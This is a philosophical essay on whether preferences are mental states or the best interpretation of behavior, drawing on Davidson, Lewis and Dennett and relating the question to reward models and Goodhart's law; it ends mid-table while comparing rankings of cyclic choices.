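# Preferences as the best interpretation of behavior, and whether a reward model can get them wrong

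## What does it mean for a preference to be the best fit to behavior?

A preference is a ranking of options. If someone ranks tea above coffee, other people can use that ranking to explain what she orders and to guess what she will order next. Philosophers and economists disagree about what kind of fact such a ranking is. An interpretation of a person assigns her beliefs and desires that make sense of what she does and says, and interpretationists hold that she has whatever beliefs and desires the best interpretation assigns her. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett developed the best-known versions of this view in the 1970s and 1980s. The dispute now has practical importance because developers of AI systems fit mathematical models to people's judgments and treat the result as a stand-in for what people want.

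Suppose we want to know whether Nora prefers reading or scrolling on her phone in the evenings. She says that she wants to read. Over thirty evenings, with a novel and her phone both within reach, she reads on nine and scrolls on twenty-one. She often complains about the scrolling the next morning, but she has never complained about an evening with the novel. She has twice deleted the app that takes up most of that time, and reinstalled it both times.

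### Three answers

Nora's choice to pick up her phone instead of a novel at nine o'clock on Tuesday is an event, while a preference isn't tied to a particular evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning an agent's evaluation of one item against another. Many theorists also require preferences to be transitive, so that if Nora ranks reading above television and television above scrolling, she ranks reading above scrolling. Real people break this rule. Someone who can't taste one extra grain of sugar may rate neighboring cups equally in a row of a thousand coffees, each with one more grain than the one before, and still prefer the first cup to the last. Davidson nonetheless argued that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefers", much as it is part of the meaning of "longer than". An interpreter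 who agrees with him will look for a transitive ranking behind inconsistent behavior.

Mentalists hold that Nora's preference is a state of mind that helps cause what she does. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) defends this position and compares preferences to electrons, which are real even though nobody observes them directly. A mentalist can't infer Nora's preference from the thirty evenings alone. She may prefer reading but be too tired to act on that preference, or she may prefer scrolling and talk about novels because of the sort of person she would like to be. Her behavior fits both explanations, but only one describes her actual state of mind.

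Revealed preference theorists consider only choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice and dropping mental states from the theory. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) distinguishes three things that now share the name: a research program for deriving utility functions from choice data, a thesis about evidence (economists should consult only choices), and a thesis about what preferences are (patterns in choice). Only the third competes with mentalism. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the resulting position as leaving no gap between choosing and preferring.

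On the simplest definition of preference in terms of choice, Nora finds X at least as good as Y if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. She has chosen the phone over the novel and the novel over the phone, so each is at least as good as the other. This implies that she is indifferent between them, which is odd. A theorist can avoid this result by including in each option whether Nora is rested or tired. If she reads when rested and scrolls when tired, then she prefers reading-when-rested to scrolling-when-rested, and scrolling-when-tired to reading-when-tired. These preferences don't conflict, but the theorist can no longer say that on the tired evenings she failed to do what she wanted.

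Beck presses two standard objections that go deeper than this oddity. The first is that choices can rest on mistaken beliefs. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado, anyone who concludes that he likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict his next meal badly. Nora may be in a similar position on some evenings, when she picks up her phone to answer one message, expects it to take a minute, and is still on it at eleven. She never chose to spend two hours on the phone instead of reading the novel. The second objection is that if her preference for scrolling is just her scrolling, then "she scrolled because she preferred to" only means "she scrolled because she scrolled" and doesn't explain her behavior.

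Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends the behavioral reading against its usual dismissal by philosophers. According to Beck, the argument is that economists' models need preferences over very finely described options (tea before an important meeting, coffee on a free day), while the desires people cite in everyday explanations are much coarser. Beck replies that a preference could still be a mental state if one identifies it by its causal role rather than its inner makeup. This exchange is about a technical term in economics, though, and Beck himself allows that a revealed preference theorist may mean something mental when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine. The standing of the view is unclear even within economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not followed Samuelson's radical proposal,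 while Dietrich and List find behaviorism still influential there. For a question about Nora in the everyday sense of "prefer", the belief objection seems decisive to both mentalists and interpretationists, and it is hard to see a good reply.

Interpretationists ask which ranking makes best sense of Nora as a whole. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak describes a similar case, a person who generally gets up at seven to run but occasionally oversleeps. Most of us would say that this person prefers to exercise in the morning. Buchak generalizes this judgment into a procedure. The interpreter starts from the preferences that the person's conduct expresses, finds the closest set that obeys the axioms of rational preference, and infers beliefs and desires from that set. The interpreter attributes whatever still does not fit to carelessness, confusion or weakness of will. If no set that obeys the axioms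 comes close, the interpreter stops treating the person as acting intentionally.

Nora is a harder case than the runner because she lapses more often than not. The answer then depends largely on what "closest" means, and Buchak offers several readings. If the closest ranking is the one that departs least from her choices, it puts scrolling first, because that ranking fails to fit nine evenings while one with reading first fails to fit twenty-one. If closeness also includes fit with what she says, or with what she would endorse with a clear head, her complaints and the deleted app favor reading. An interpretationist who counts everything she does and says has a fair case that she prefers reading and frequently lapses into scrolling, though the case is not overwhelming, since she did put the app back.

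*Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines* (Cameron, 2013) gives an example of how much an interpreter may need to consider. A boy near a basketball court throws a ball at you. He could be inviting you to play. He has often played, so he knows the game and seems to like it. But he tells his father that people like him because he is on the team, which suggests that he plays at least partly for social standing. You have little standing, and classmates who enforce the pecking order are watching, so it now seems more likely that he means to annoy you. To explain one throw, the interpreter has had to consider the boy's friendships, his quarrels with his father and his beliefs about who is watching, and make each attribution fit with the rest.

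Cameron also explains how this view differs from the old behaviorism, which held that statements about the mind translate into statements about behavior. Interpretationists offer no such translation, and they accept that endlessly many different lives could each support attributing the same desire. They can even allow that Nora's preference for reading is identical with some state of her brain and causes her to open the book, but they deny that she needs any particular sort of inner organization to have that preference.

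Mentalists and interpretationists may well agree about Nora as described, but they disagree about a different case. Suppose she has an internal state that represents scrolling as better than reading, but nothing she does or says, or would do or say in any circumstances, gives a sign of it. A mentalist can say that she prefers scrolling and that nobody will ever know, whereas an interpretationist would say she has no such preference.

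### Finding out and making it so

Everyone in this dispute agrees that we learn what Nora wants by interpreting her. On the evidential reading of "best interpretation", which a mentalist accepts, interpretation is how we find out about preferences, much as a doctor diagnoses an illness from its symptoms. The preferences exist whether or not we can discover them this way. On the constitutive reading, for Nora to have a preference is for the best interpretation of her to assign it, so once all the evidence is in and the best interpretation is settled, that interpretation cannot be wrong about her preferences.

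A similar distinction appears in the debate about translation. W. V. O. Quine argued that nothing settles the correct translation of a sentence from an unknown language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that Quine's doubt is constitutive. He thought that there is no determinate meaning to find, not that translators lack the skill or tools to find it. Interpretationists are less skeptical, since they think that people do have beliefs and desires. But like Quine, they think that the facts consist in what an interpreter could in principle recover.

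Byrne makes the idea more exact in *Interpretivism*. He imagines an Ideal Interpreter, a human being who knows all the relevant facts and never misapplies the rules of interpretation. Applied to preferences, his formula is that Nora prefers reading to scrolling if and only if the Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to attribute that preference to her. The interpreter can't start with a list of Nora's attitudes, because that would make the formula trivial. The standard is the interpreter's judgment, not Nora's opinion of herself or her sister's guess.

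Byrne himself warns against reading the formula as an account of what makes Nora's preference a fact. An "if and only if" doesn't require either side to be more basic. An interpreter who attributes preferences also has beliefs of her own, so the account already uses facts of the kind it would have to explain. He adds that Lewis does not count as an interpretivist in Byrne's sense, because Lewis was asking how the physical facts about a person determine what that person believes and desires. Cameron draws a related distinction. "Analytic" interpretationists say that someone has a thought in virtue of being interpretable as having it, which exposes them directly to the charge of circularity. "Derivative" interpretationists say that a rational pattern in the person's life makes the thought hers, and that she is interpretable as a consequence. They avoid the circularity if they can describe the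 pattern without mentioning interpreters.

These differences matter more to a theory of mind than to the question of whether a reward model can get preferences wrong. All of these positions, including Byrne's formula, imply that there are no truths about Nora's preferences beyond what the best interpretation of her captures, whereas a mentalist can accept such truths.

### From rankings to numbers

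A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If we know only that Nora prefers reading to scrolling, we can assign them 2 and 1, or 900 and 3. Her preferences among gambles narrow the choice of numbers. Suppose she ranks an idle evening in a power cut lowest, and is indifferent between a guaranteed evening of scrolling and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of reading and a 60 percent chance of the power cut. If we set the power cut at 0 and reading at 1, scrolling must get the expected utility of the gamble, which is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a function of this kind always exists if someone's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

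A similar dispute arises about utility. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) contrasts theorists who think utilities are psychologically real with those who think they merely represent an agent's preferences. Buchak also asks whether preferences define the utility function or only help us discover it. One can hold that preferences define utility and still think utility is real, as functionalists do. They identify a mental state by its role in producing behavior.

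A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. Nora's might be to read when she is rested, scroll when she is tired and her phone is in reach, and read when she is tired and her phone is in another room. It doesn't rank her options or assign them utilities. It also covers evenings that never happen, so an observer sees only the part that applies to her actual evenings.

A reward model is a learned function that scores the outputs of an AI system. To train one, developers typically have a language model write two answers to the same request and ask a person which is better. They collect many such comparisons and adjust the function r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They usually calculate these probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person picks A over B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a chance of one half, a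 lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Treating Nora's thirty evenings as thirty comparisons gives scrolling a lead of about 0.85, which matches its 70 percent share. Developers then train the AI system itself to produce outputs that score well.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. For example, the goal V might be how well Nora's evenings go by her own ranking, and the measure, or proxy, U might be the number of minutes her e-reader shows an open book. While nobody is trying to raise U, the two rise and fall together. But a program given the task of raising U can keep a novel open on the e-reader all evening while Nora scrolls on her phone, which raises U and leaves V unchanged. With a reward model, U is the learned score and V is the preference the developers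 want the model to capture.

Stated this way, the law presupposes a definite V against which one could in principle check U, although some writers on AI alignment deny that humans have one. A mentalist can say that V is the ranking in Nora's head, but for an interpretationist V exists only as the best interpretation of what Nora does and says. Can U then fail to match V? And is there just one V?

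## How did Davidson, Lewis and Dennett think the best interpretation is found?

If Nora's preference for reading exists only as part of the best interpretation of her, whether anything can misrepresent it depends on what makes one interpretation better than another. Davidson, Lewis and Dennett answered this question in enough detail for us to follow their methods step by step. Davidson and Lewis asked how to work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from facts that can be stated without mentioning them, a task they called radical interpretation. Dennett asked when we can predict something's behavior better by treating it as having beliefs and desires than by treating it as a physical object.

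### Sentences a speaker would prefer true

On her way home, Nora makes a detour to a bookshop that may already have closed. Suppose the detour is 3 units of trouble for her. It is worth making if the probability of finding the shop open, multiplied by the value she puts on the book, is more than 3. She may think the shop is probably open and want the book moderately (0.8 × 5 = 4), or she may think it is probably closed and want the book badly (0.2 × 20 = 4). The detour fits both explanations. Someone who knew either her beliefs or her desires could use the detour to learn something about the other, but a radical interpreter knows neither.

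Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection that includes his 1980 essay "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action", credits Frank Ramsey with the way out. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician of the 1920s, began by finding an event that a person considers exactly as likely as not, using only her choices. Say Nora prefers a novel to a magazine and doesn't care in itself how a certain coin lands. Offer her one gamble that pays the novel on heads and the magazine on tails, and another that pays them the other way round. If she is indifferent between the two gambles, and p is her probability for heads, then

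p × u(novel) + (1 − p) × u(magazine) = p × u(magazine) + (1 − p) × u(novel)

This simplifies to (2p − 1) × (u(novel) − u(magazine)) = 0. Since she prefers the novel, the second factor isn't zero, so p must be 1/2.

The interpreter can then use the coin to measure Nora's utilities. If she is indifferent between a newspaper and a toss for the novel or the magazine, the newspaper's utility is halfway between theirs, and further tosses divide the scale as finely as the interpreter likes. The interpreter can use this scale to work out her degrees of belief about everything else. If the magazine has utility 0 and the novel 1, and she is indifferent between something with utility 0.7 and a gamble that gives her the novel if it rains tomorrow and the magazine if it doesn't, then her probability for rain is 0.7. Ramsey's method doesn't require telling Nora the chances, as we did when we compared scrolling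 with a gamble on a power cut.

It does require Nora's choices to be consistent. No assignment of numbers would fit preferences that ran in a circle. Anyone whose choices break the theory's rules can also be offered a Dutch book, a set of bets that she would accept one by one and that together lose her money whatever happens. Davidson treats these rules, like transitivity, as part of what the words mean, so an interpreter may assume a good deal of consistency from the start. He says that people's choices in experiments seldom satisfy the theory perfectly but don't often depart from it absurdly. So the theory is a fair rough description of people, though it hardly fixes exact numbers for any of them.

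Ramsey's method also assumes that Nora understands the experimenter's description of a gamble as he does. Davidson notes that experimental results have repeatedly challenged this assumption. The interpreter can't solve the problem by working out what she means before studying her choices, because what she says depends on both what she means and what she believes. If Nora looks at a bull and says "That's a cow", she may have mistaken the animal, or she may use "cow" for both sexes. It helps to check what else she says, for example whether she accepts "That's an udder" in front of cows but not in front of bulls. But each guess about what she means still involves a guess about what she believes.

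For this reason Davidson (1974), in *Belief and the basis of meaning*, held that an interpreter must work out meanings and beliefs together. Here, as in his 1973 paper "Radical Interpretation", the interpreter's evidence was the sentences that a speaker holds true. By 1980 he thought this evidence was insufficient, because what a sentence means depends partly on how strongly the speaker takes other sentences to support it, and knowing only whether she holds each sentence true doesn't reveal that. Also, nobody can tell that Nora holds a sentence true without assuming something about what she is trying to do when she utters it, so the evidence already depended on assumptions about the speaker's desires.

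Davidson's unified theory takes as its evidence which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true. An interpreter could in principle discover that Nora would rather have one sentence true than another without understanding either of them. Her preference depends on what she takes the sentences to mean, how much she values the situations they describe, and how likely she thinks those situations are. Davidson wants to recover all three from her preferences. He admits that preferring a sentence true is a psychological attitude, and a fairly complicated one, so he isn't reducing the mind to something non-mental. But the interpreter can start without knowing the content of any of Nora's attitudes.

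Ramsey's gambles are no use at this stage, because the interpreter can't tell that a sentence describes a gamble until she understands it. Davidson turns instead to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose version of decision theory has no special place for gambles. Jeffrey assigns probabilities and desirabilities to the same things, namely propositions, and Davidson puts uninterpreted sentences in their place. The central axiom concerns any two sentences s and t that can't both be true:

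des(s or t) = w × des(s) + (1 − w) × des(t)

The weight w is the probability of s divided by the combined probability of the two sentences. The desirability of a sentence is thus the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how probable they are. For example, if Nora values winning a bet at 4 and losing it at −1, and thinks that the next card has a one-in-four chance of being a club, then "Nora bets a dollar that the next card is a club" has a desirability of 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0.25.

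Now let t be the negation of s, so that the two probabilities add up to 1 and w is just prob(s). The sentence "s or not s" is true whatever happens, so its truth is neither good news nor bad news, and Jeffrey gives it a desirability of 0. The axiom becomes 0 = prob(s) × des(s) + (1 − prob(s)) × des(not s), and solving for the probability gives

prob(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s)/des(not s))

Suppose "The bookshop is open" has a desirability of 3 for Nora and its negation has a desirability of −1. Then her probability that the shop is open is 1 / (1 + 3), or one quarter. This agrees with ordinary experience. If someone would be delighted to hear that the shop is open and barely disappointed to hear that it isn't, they didn't expect it to be open.

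To use the formula, the interpreter must know which sentence is the negation of which, but she doesn't yet understand any of Nora's words. Davidson proposes that she identify negation from Nora's preferences. If Nora preferred both a sentence and its negation to a logical truth, the formula would give a probability below 0 or above 1. So at most one of them can be better than a logical truth, and by the same reasoning at most one can be worse. The interpreter looks for an expression in Nora's language that joins sentences in pairs and obeys this rule. Davidson concentrates on "not both", because logicians can define all the other basic connectives from it. "Not both s and s" amounts to "not s", and "not both s and not s" is a logical truth, so the interpreter can state the whole rule using only this expression and Nora's preferences. He argues that any expression that passes the test for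 all sentences must mean "not both", as long as the negations it forms aren't all equally desirable.

The interpreter can now measure the probability and desirability of every sentence, but she still hasn't translated any sentence about the world. To do that, she needs to know what causes Nora's attitudes. If Nora gives a high probability to "The coffee is ready" when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, the interpreter tentatively concludes that the sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready. Nora's patterns of inference reveal more of her language's logic. A sign that lets her infer "b is F" from "a is F" is probably the sign for identity. The interpreter translates words further removed from observation last, using what Nora counts as evidence for applying them.

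The interpreter relies on the principle of charity at each step. She assumes that Nora's beliefs are largely consistent and that Nora is right about most of what is in plain view. When she can't interpret Nora as agreeing with her about everything, Davidson says she should give more weight to agreement about general laws than about particular cases, and more to agreement about what anyone can observe than about what is hidden or inferred. He thinks she has to be charitable, because she couldn't understand a speaker whose beliefs made little sense by her own standards.

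Davidson wasn't worried that this makes every interpretation a projection of the interpreter's own outlook. Marcia Cavell explains why in her introduction to the collection. Using the interpreter's own standards would make the result subjective only if we had some other idea of what beliefs and desires are really like, and Davidson thought we don't. A mentalist thinks we do, and will see charity as a useful rule of thumb that can mislead.

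Davidson did not mean the unified theory as an account of how people understand one another in everyday life, nor did he expect anyone to be fully rational. On his view, Nora's scrolling is irrational by her own standards if it goes against her judgment about what would be best. Her desire to scroll causes the scrolling and even gives her some reason for it, but her overall judgment in favor of reading somehow doesn't affect what she does. An interpreter can describe such a lapse only because so much else that Nora does makes sense.

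### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including his history and what would happen if things were different, but nothing about his mind. The problem is to work out from these facts what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis doesn't suppose that anyone could do this. He uses the all-knowing interpreter to ask how the physical facts settle the mental ones.

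The constraints on a solution come from what Lewis calls our general theory of persons, which philosophers usually call folk psychology. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, compares people's grasp of this theory to their grasp of grammar. People follow the theory's principles fluently and can recognize them when someone else spells them out, but would struggle to list them unaided. Lewis lists six principles, the first two of which concern Karl's beliefs and desires.

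Under the Rationalization Principle, the beliefs and desires we assign to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Given these beliefs and desires, the movement he makes at a given moment should have at least as much expected utility as any other movement his body could make then. Lewis counts only bare movement as behavior here. Karl's fingers following a certain path is behavior in this sense, but his signing a check isn't, because anyone who calls it signing a check has already interpreted him.

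Under the Principle of Charity, we should interpret Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. We have to judge this by our own standards, since, as Lewis suggests, there are no others we could sensibly use. The crude version of the principle gives Karl our own opinions and tastes, but Lewis prefers a version that allows for the life Karl has led. In this version, a single way of learning from evidence should lead to roughly our beliefs given our evidence and roughly Karl's beliefs given his. A single set of basic values should also lead to roughly our desires given our beliefs and roughly Karl's desires given his. The fit only has to be rough because upbringings differ, and Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

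Lewis's other four principles connect these attitudes with language. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should usually want to say it only when one is, and should expect his neighbors to want the same. A finite and reasonably simple set of rules should generate the meanings of his sentences. His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, and his attitudes should be the same whether we express them in his language or ours.

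Lewis favored the opposite order from Davidson. He would first settle Karl's beliefs and desires, treating speech as one more kind of behavior to rationalize, and only then turn to meanings. He complained that Davidson paid too much attention to what speakers say they believe and too little to what their other behavior shows about their beliefs. Davidson's unified theory, published six years later, addresses much of this complaint because it derives beliefs from preferences. But those are preferences between sentences, so the theory covers only creatures that have a language.

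Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that Lewis's first two principles are trivial on one reading, because whatever Karl does will confirm them. Whether he raises his arm or keeps it down, we say that he wanted to. This is a fair objection to Rationalization when we apply it to one movement at a time, but Lewis later gave a considerably stricter version.

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis divided the constraints on interpretation into principles of fit and principles of humanity. The principles of fit tie the content of a mental state to its causes and effects. In passages that Elliott quotes, Lewis writes that a state we interpret as an intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up, and that a state typically caused by round things before the eyes is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round.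 Elliott compares assigning contents to mental states with assigning numbers to temperatures. The numbers help us keep track of how temperatures relate to one another, even though hot water has no number inside it. Contents do the same for states in a network of causes and effects.

For beliefs and desires taken together, one can state the condition exactly. Let P be a probability function that represents what Nora would believe before she had any evidence, and let U give the utility of each possible outcome. After she receives evidence e, her beliefs are P(·|e), the result of updating P on e. The expected utility of a piece of behavior b is then

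EU(b | e) = Σ P(o | e and b) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

P and U together fit Nora if and only if, for every body of evidence she might receive, what she would do in response has at least as high an expected utility as any alternative.

The words "every body of evidence" make this much harder to satisfy than a requirement to explain one movement. The same P and U must account for what Nora would do if she saw that the bookshop was open, if she saw that it was closed, and if someone told her that it had burned down last night. She will never receive most of this evidence, so an interpretation has to fit what she would do as well as what she actually does.

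No real person satisfies the condition exactly, and Elliott argues that Lewis never thought anyone did. In Elliott's account, Lewis required only that the right interpretation make Karl roughly rational, meaning more rational than not, with room for error. Critics often take Lewis to require the interpretation that makes Karl as rational as possible. But Lewis thought people only manage to approximate ideal decision theory, since living up to it would take enormous amounts of memory and calculation.

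### The saucer of mud

Lewis recognized that fit alone still isn't enough. Suppose Nora puts a cup under the office coffee machine and presses the button. One interpretation is that she wants coffee and expects the machine to produce some. Another is that she wants mud and expects it to produce mud. On either interpretation, she allows a 5 percent chance that nothing will come out.

| | Coffee interpretation | Mud interpretation |
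|---|---|---|
| Probability that pressing the button produces coffee | 0.95 | 0 |
| Probability that pressing the button produces mud | 0 | 0.95 |
| Utility of coffee | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of mud | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility of pressing the button | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected utility of walking away | 0 | 0 |

The two interpretations explain her pressing the button equally well. Whatever Nora does next, an interpreter can still reconcile it with a desire for mud by attributing a strange enough belief to her, because changes to the probabilities can make up for changes to the utilities. When the coffee comes out and she drinks it, for example, the interpreter can say she thinks drinking it will get her some mud later.

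Lewis uses the principles of humanity to exclude interpretations like this one. Under these principles, the better interpretation gives Nora the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived her life. In years of using this machine, she has only seen it make coffee, so she has no reason to expect mud. The desire for mud that this interpretation gives her is also unreasonable. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked what we would make of someone who said he wanted a saucer of mud. We would ask what he wanted it for, and if he said he wanted it for nothing in particular, we wouldn't understand him. Lewis borrowed the example to show that there are limits on what we can intelligibly take someone to want for its own sake.

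The limit applies to basic desires, meaning desires for something as an end rather than as a means. Nora could still want a saucer of mud to repot a cactus or test her garden soil. The limit is also only a presumption, so strong enough evidence about an unusual person could overturn it.

Humanity and the crude form of charity can give different results when a reasonable belief is false. Suppose that someone filled the machine with mud overnight. If we made Nora's beliefs true wherever possible, we would conclude that she expected mud and, since she pressed the button, wanted it. Under humanity, we would instead assign her a false belief, because anyone with her experience would have expected coffee. Lewis had already allowed for this in his refined version of charity in 1974, so the later name mostly reflects a change of emphasis.

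The principles of humanity don't help much with Nora's evenings, however, because wanting to read a novel and wanting to scroll through a phone are both reasonable for someone with her life. The principles exclude bizarre interpretations, but the choice between two ordinary ones depends on how well each fits everything else about her.

Lewis also changed his mind about whom an interpretation has to fit. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) says that he stated the problem too individualistically in the original paper. His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this type. Suppose the same state has different effects in a defective 58C. If we considered only that calculator, we would have no reason to interpret the state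 that way. But we still say, rightly in Lewis's view, that it has that number in register 17. Lewis thinks we should interpret Karl similarly, by finding the scheme that best connects physical states with attitudes across his whole kind, presumably human beings. Karl has whatever attitudes that scheme assigns to him.

As a result, Nora could have a preference that an interpreter who studied only her would never assign. Lewis accepted this, as long as such cases remained exceptional. He wrote that the best scheme is "ipso facto correct", meaning that there is no further fact about Karl's attitudes that it could get wrong. He allowed that attitudes are indeterminate wherever equally good schemes conflict.

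### Betting on a pattern

In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett described the intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purposes, and then predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires, given those beliefs. If Nora wants a book and knows that the shop closes at six, we predict that she will leave work in time. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, in which we predict from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we assume that a thing will work as designed, as most of us do with an alarm clock.

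We judge the intentional stance by how well it predicts relative to the effort it takes. Dennett (1991) points out in *Real Patterns* that anyone can predict that a person will duck if you throw a brick at him, but nobody could predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals through his nerves to his muscles.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that beliefs and desires might then be just a convenience for creatures who can't do the physics. He imagined extraterrestrials intelligent enough to predict everything we do from physics alone. Dennett replied that such beings would still be missing something. In his example, a human overhears one side of a phone call in which someone says that the boss is coming to dinner and asks for a bottle of wine. She predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and some wine. A Martian could calculate the arrival too,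 but he would be baffled that she had predicted it from so little information. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, a Spanish essay on this reply, takes Dennett to mean that some predictions are available only to those who adopt the higher stances. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with a Martian who can already calculate every movement. Dennett's reply is more defensible if he means that the Martian misses the generalization that the guests would have arrived just the same by a different road or in a taxi.

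"Real Patterns" explains what it takes for such a generalization to describe something real. Dennett prints six pictures, each a grid of 900 dots. A program produced all of them by drawing five black bars on a white background and adding random errors, more in some pictures than in others. We could transmit any of the pictures by listing whether each dot is black or white, which takes 900 bits. If most of the dots follow the bar pattern, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett borrows a definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, on which a series is random if nothing shorter than a full listing reproduces it. A pattern is real, then, if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, even if no one has found it.

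Describing the bars can save bits even when many dots are wrong. It takes about 10 bits to say which of 900 dots is an exception, so nine stray dots add only about 90 bits to the short description of the bars. If random errors flip a quarter of the dots, listing the exceptions this way would take about 2,250 bits, more than the 900 needed to list every dot. But a code designed for that error rate needs only about 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits altogether, so describing the bars still saves some bits. If half the dots are wrong, even the best code needs all 900 bits, and describing the bars saves none.

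One of Dennett's pictures has so much noise that mentioning its bars doesn't shorten the description. Someone who knows how he made it might insist that the bars are still there, but Dennett thinks we should take seriously how odd it sounds to speak of a pattern that nobody could discern even in principle. He would presumably have the same doubt about a preference for scrolling that made no difference to anything Nora did or might do.

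A pattern that sometimes predicts wrongly can still be worth using. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to lose fairly often. Brown has found extra structure in what Jones treats as noise, so he loses less often but has to do more work. In Nora's case, Jones might bet that she will scroll every evening and expect to be wrong three times in ten. Brown might have noticed that she reads when she has slept well, so he would win more often if he kept track of her sleep. Both can make money, and Dennett counts both patterns as real. Which one to use depends on how much a wrong bet costs and how much effort the bettor can spare.

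Dennett shows how large the savings can be with the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It consists of a grid of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it was, a cell with exactly three neighbors on is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. Anyone can predict the grid's future perfectly by applying this rule. Some arrangements of cells behave like moving objects, and one could in principle build a working computer from them. Dennett quotes a calculation that a computer that could also copy itself would need about 10 trillion cells, which at one millimeter per cell would require a screen three kilometers across.

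Now suppose that this enormous arrangement is running a chess program. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or we could ask what White's best move is. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and wreck the machine. But it takes so much less work that nobody who had noticed the chess would use the first. Dennett thinks we are in the same position when we predict each other, and that a description of people in terms of beliefs and desires is far shorter than the physical one and usually right.

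The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that such a description couldn't succeed unless the brain contained matching structures, something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett disagrees, arguing that many small processes, none of which looks like a belief, can together produce behavior that roughly follows the pattern, particularly when evolution or learning has favored such behavior. So he calls himself a mild realist about beliefs, and compares them to centers of gravity. A center of gravity is a mathematical point rather than a physical object, but it is useful in physics. Dennett contrasts it with a point he made up, the center of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

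R. A. Sharpe objected that Dennett overemphasizes prediction, since we value a novelist like Proust for the variety of possible lives he shows us. Dennett agrees that people are interesting because they are unpredictable, but adds that their unpredictability is interesting only against a background of behavior we can predict. He says that in chess, the intentional stance usually rules out about ninety percent of the legal moves and leaves the rest open. By this standard, Nora's preference for reading could be real even if it did little to help us predict whether she will read tonight.

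### Three things to maximize

All three philosophers would reject the idea that Nora wanted mud from the coffee machine, but for different reasons. Davidson would object that it gives her a needless false belief about something she sees every day. Lewis would say that nobody with her life could reasonably have such a belief or such a desire. Dennett would object that the mud interpretation takes longer to state, because of the extra beliefs it needs, and predicts nothing that the coffee interpretation doesn't.

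Nora's evenings are more difficult, because the three standards can favor different answers. Davidson looks for as much rationality and agreement as he can find, but neither ranking fits everything, since putting scrolling first conflicts with her complaints and putting reading first conflicts with what she does most evenings. Lewis asks which system of attitudes would typically cause a human being to complain and behave as she does, including what she would do in situations that never arise. If she would read every night with her phone locked in a drawer, that counts in favor of reading even though nobody ever locks it away. Dennett wants the most predictive success for the least effort, and "she would rather scroll" is short and right on seventy percent of evenings. A longer account, in which she prefers reading but gives in when tired, is better by his standard only if the extra accuracy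 is worth the effort of finding out how tired she is.

Neither Davidson nor Lewis puts numbers on these trade-offs. Davidson doesn't say how many lapses an interpreter should accept in exchange for a more coherent picture of Nora, and Lewis asks only for a good balance among his principles. Dennett comes closest because he measures in bits, but he leaves the choice between a short description and an accurate one to the interpreter's purposes. To calculate which interpretation of Nora is best, someone would first have to decide how much weight to give each kind of misfit.

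## How can the best-fitting preference be calculated?

Once an interpreter has decided how to count misfit between a preference and a person's behavior, they can calculate which preference fits best. The easiest case has a few options, a record of choices, and no doubt about what the person believed. Even then, two reasonable ways of counting can produce different preferences from the same record.

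Mara spends her free hour walking, reading or scrolling. Over a few months, she chooses ten times between each pair of these options. She picks walking over reading 8 times, reading over scrolling 7 times, and scrolling over walking 6 times. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all of them.

### Counting contradicted choices

One way to measure how badly a ranking fits is to count the choices it contradicts. Three options have only six possible rankings, so we can check them all.

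| Ranking, best first | Walk or read | Read or scroll | Scroll or walk | Choices contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, read, scroll | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Scroll, walk, read | 2 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| Read, scroll, walk | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Walk, scroll, read | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
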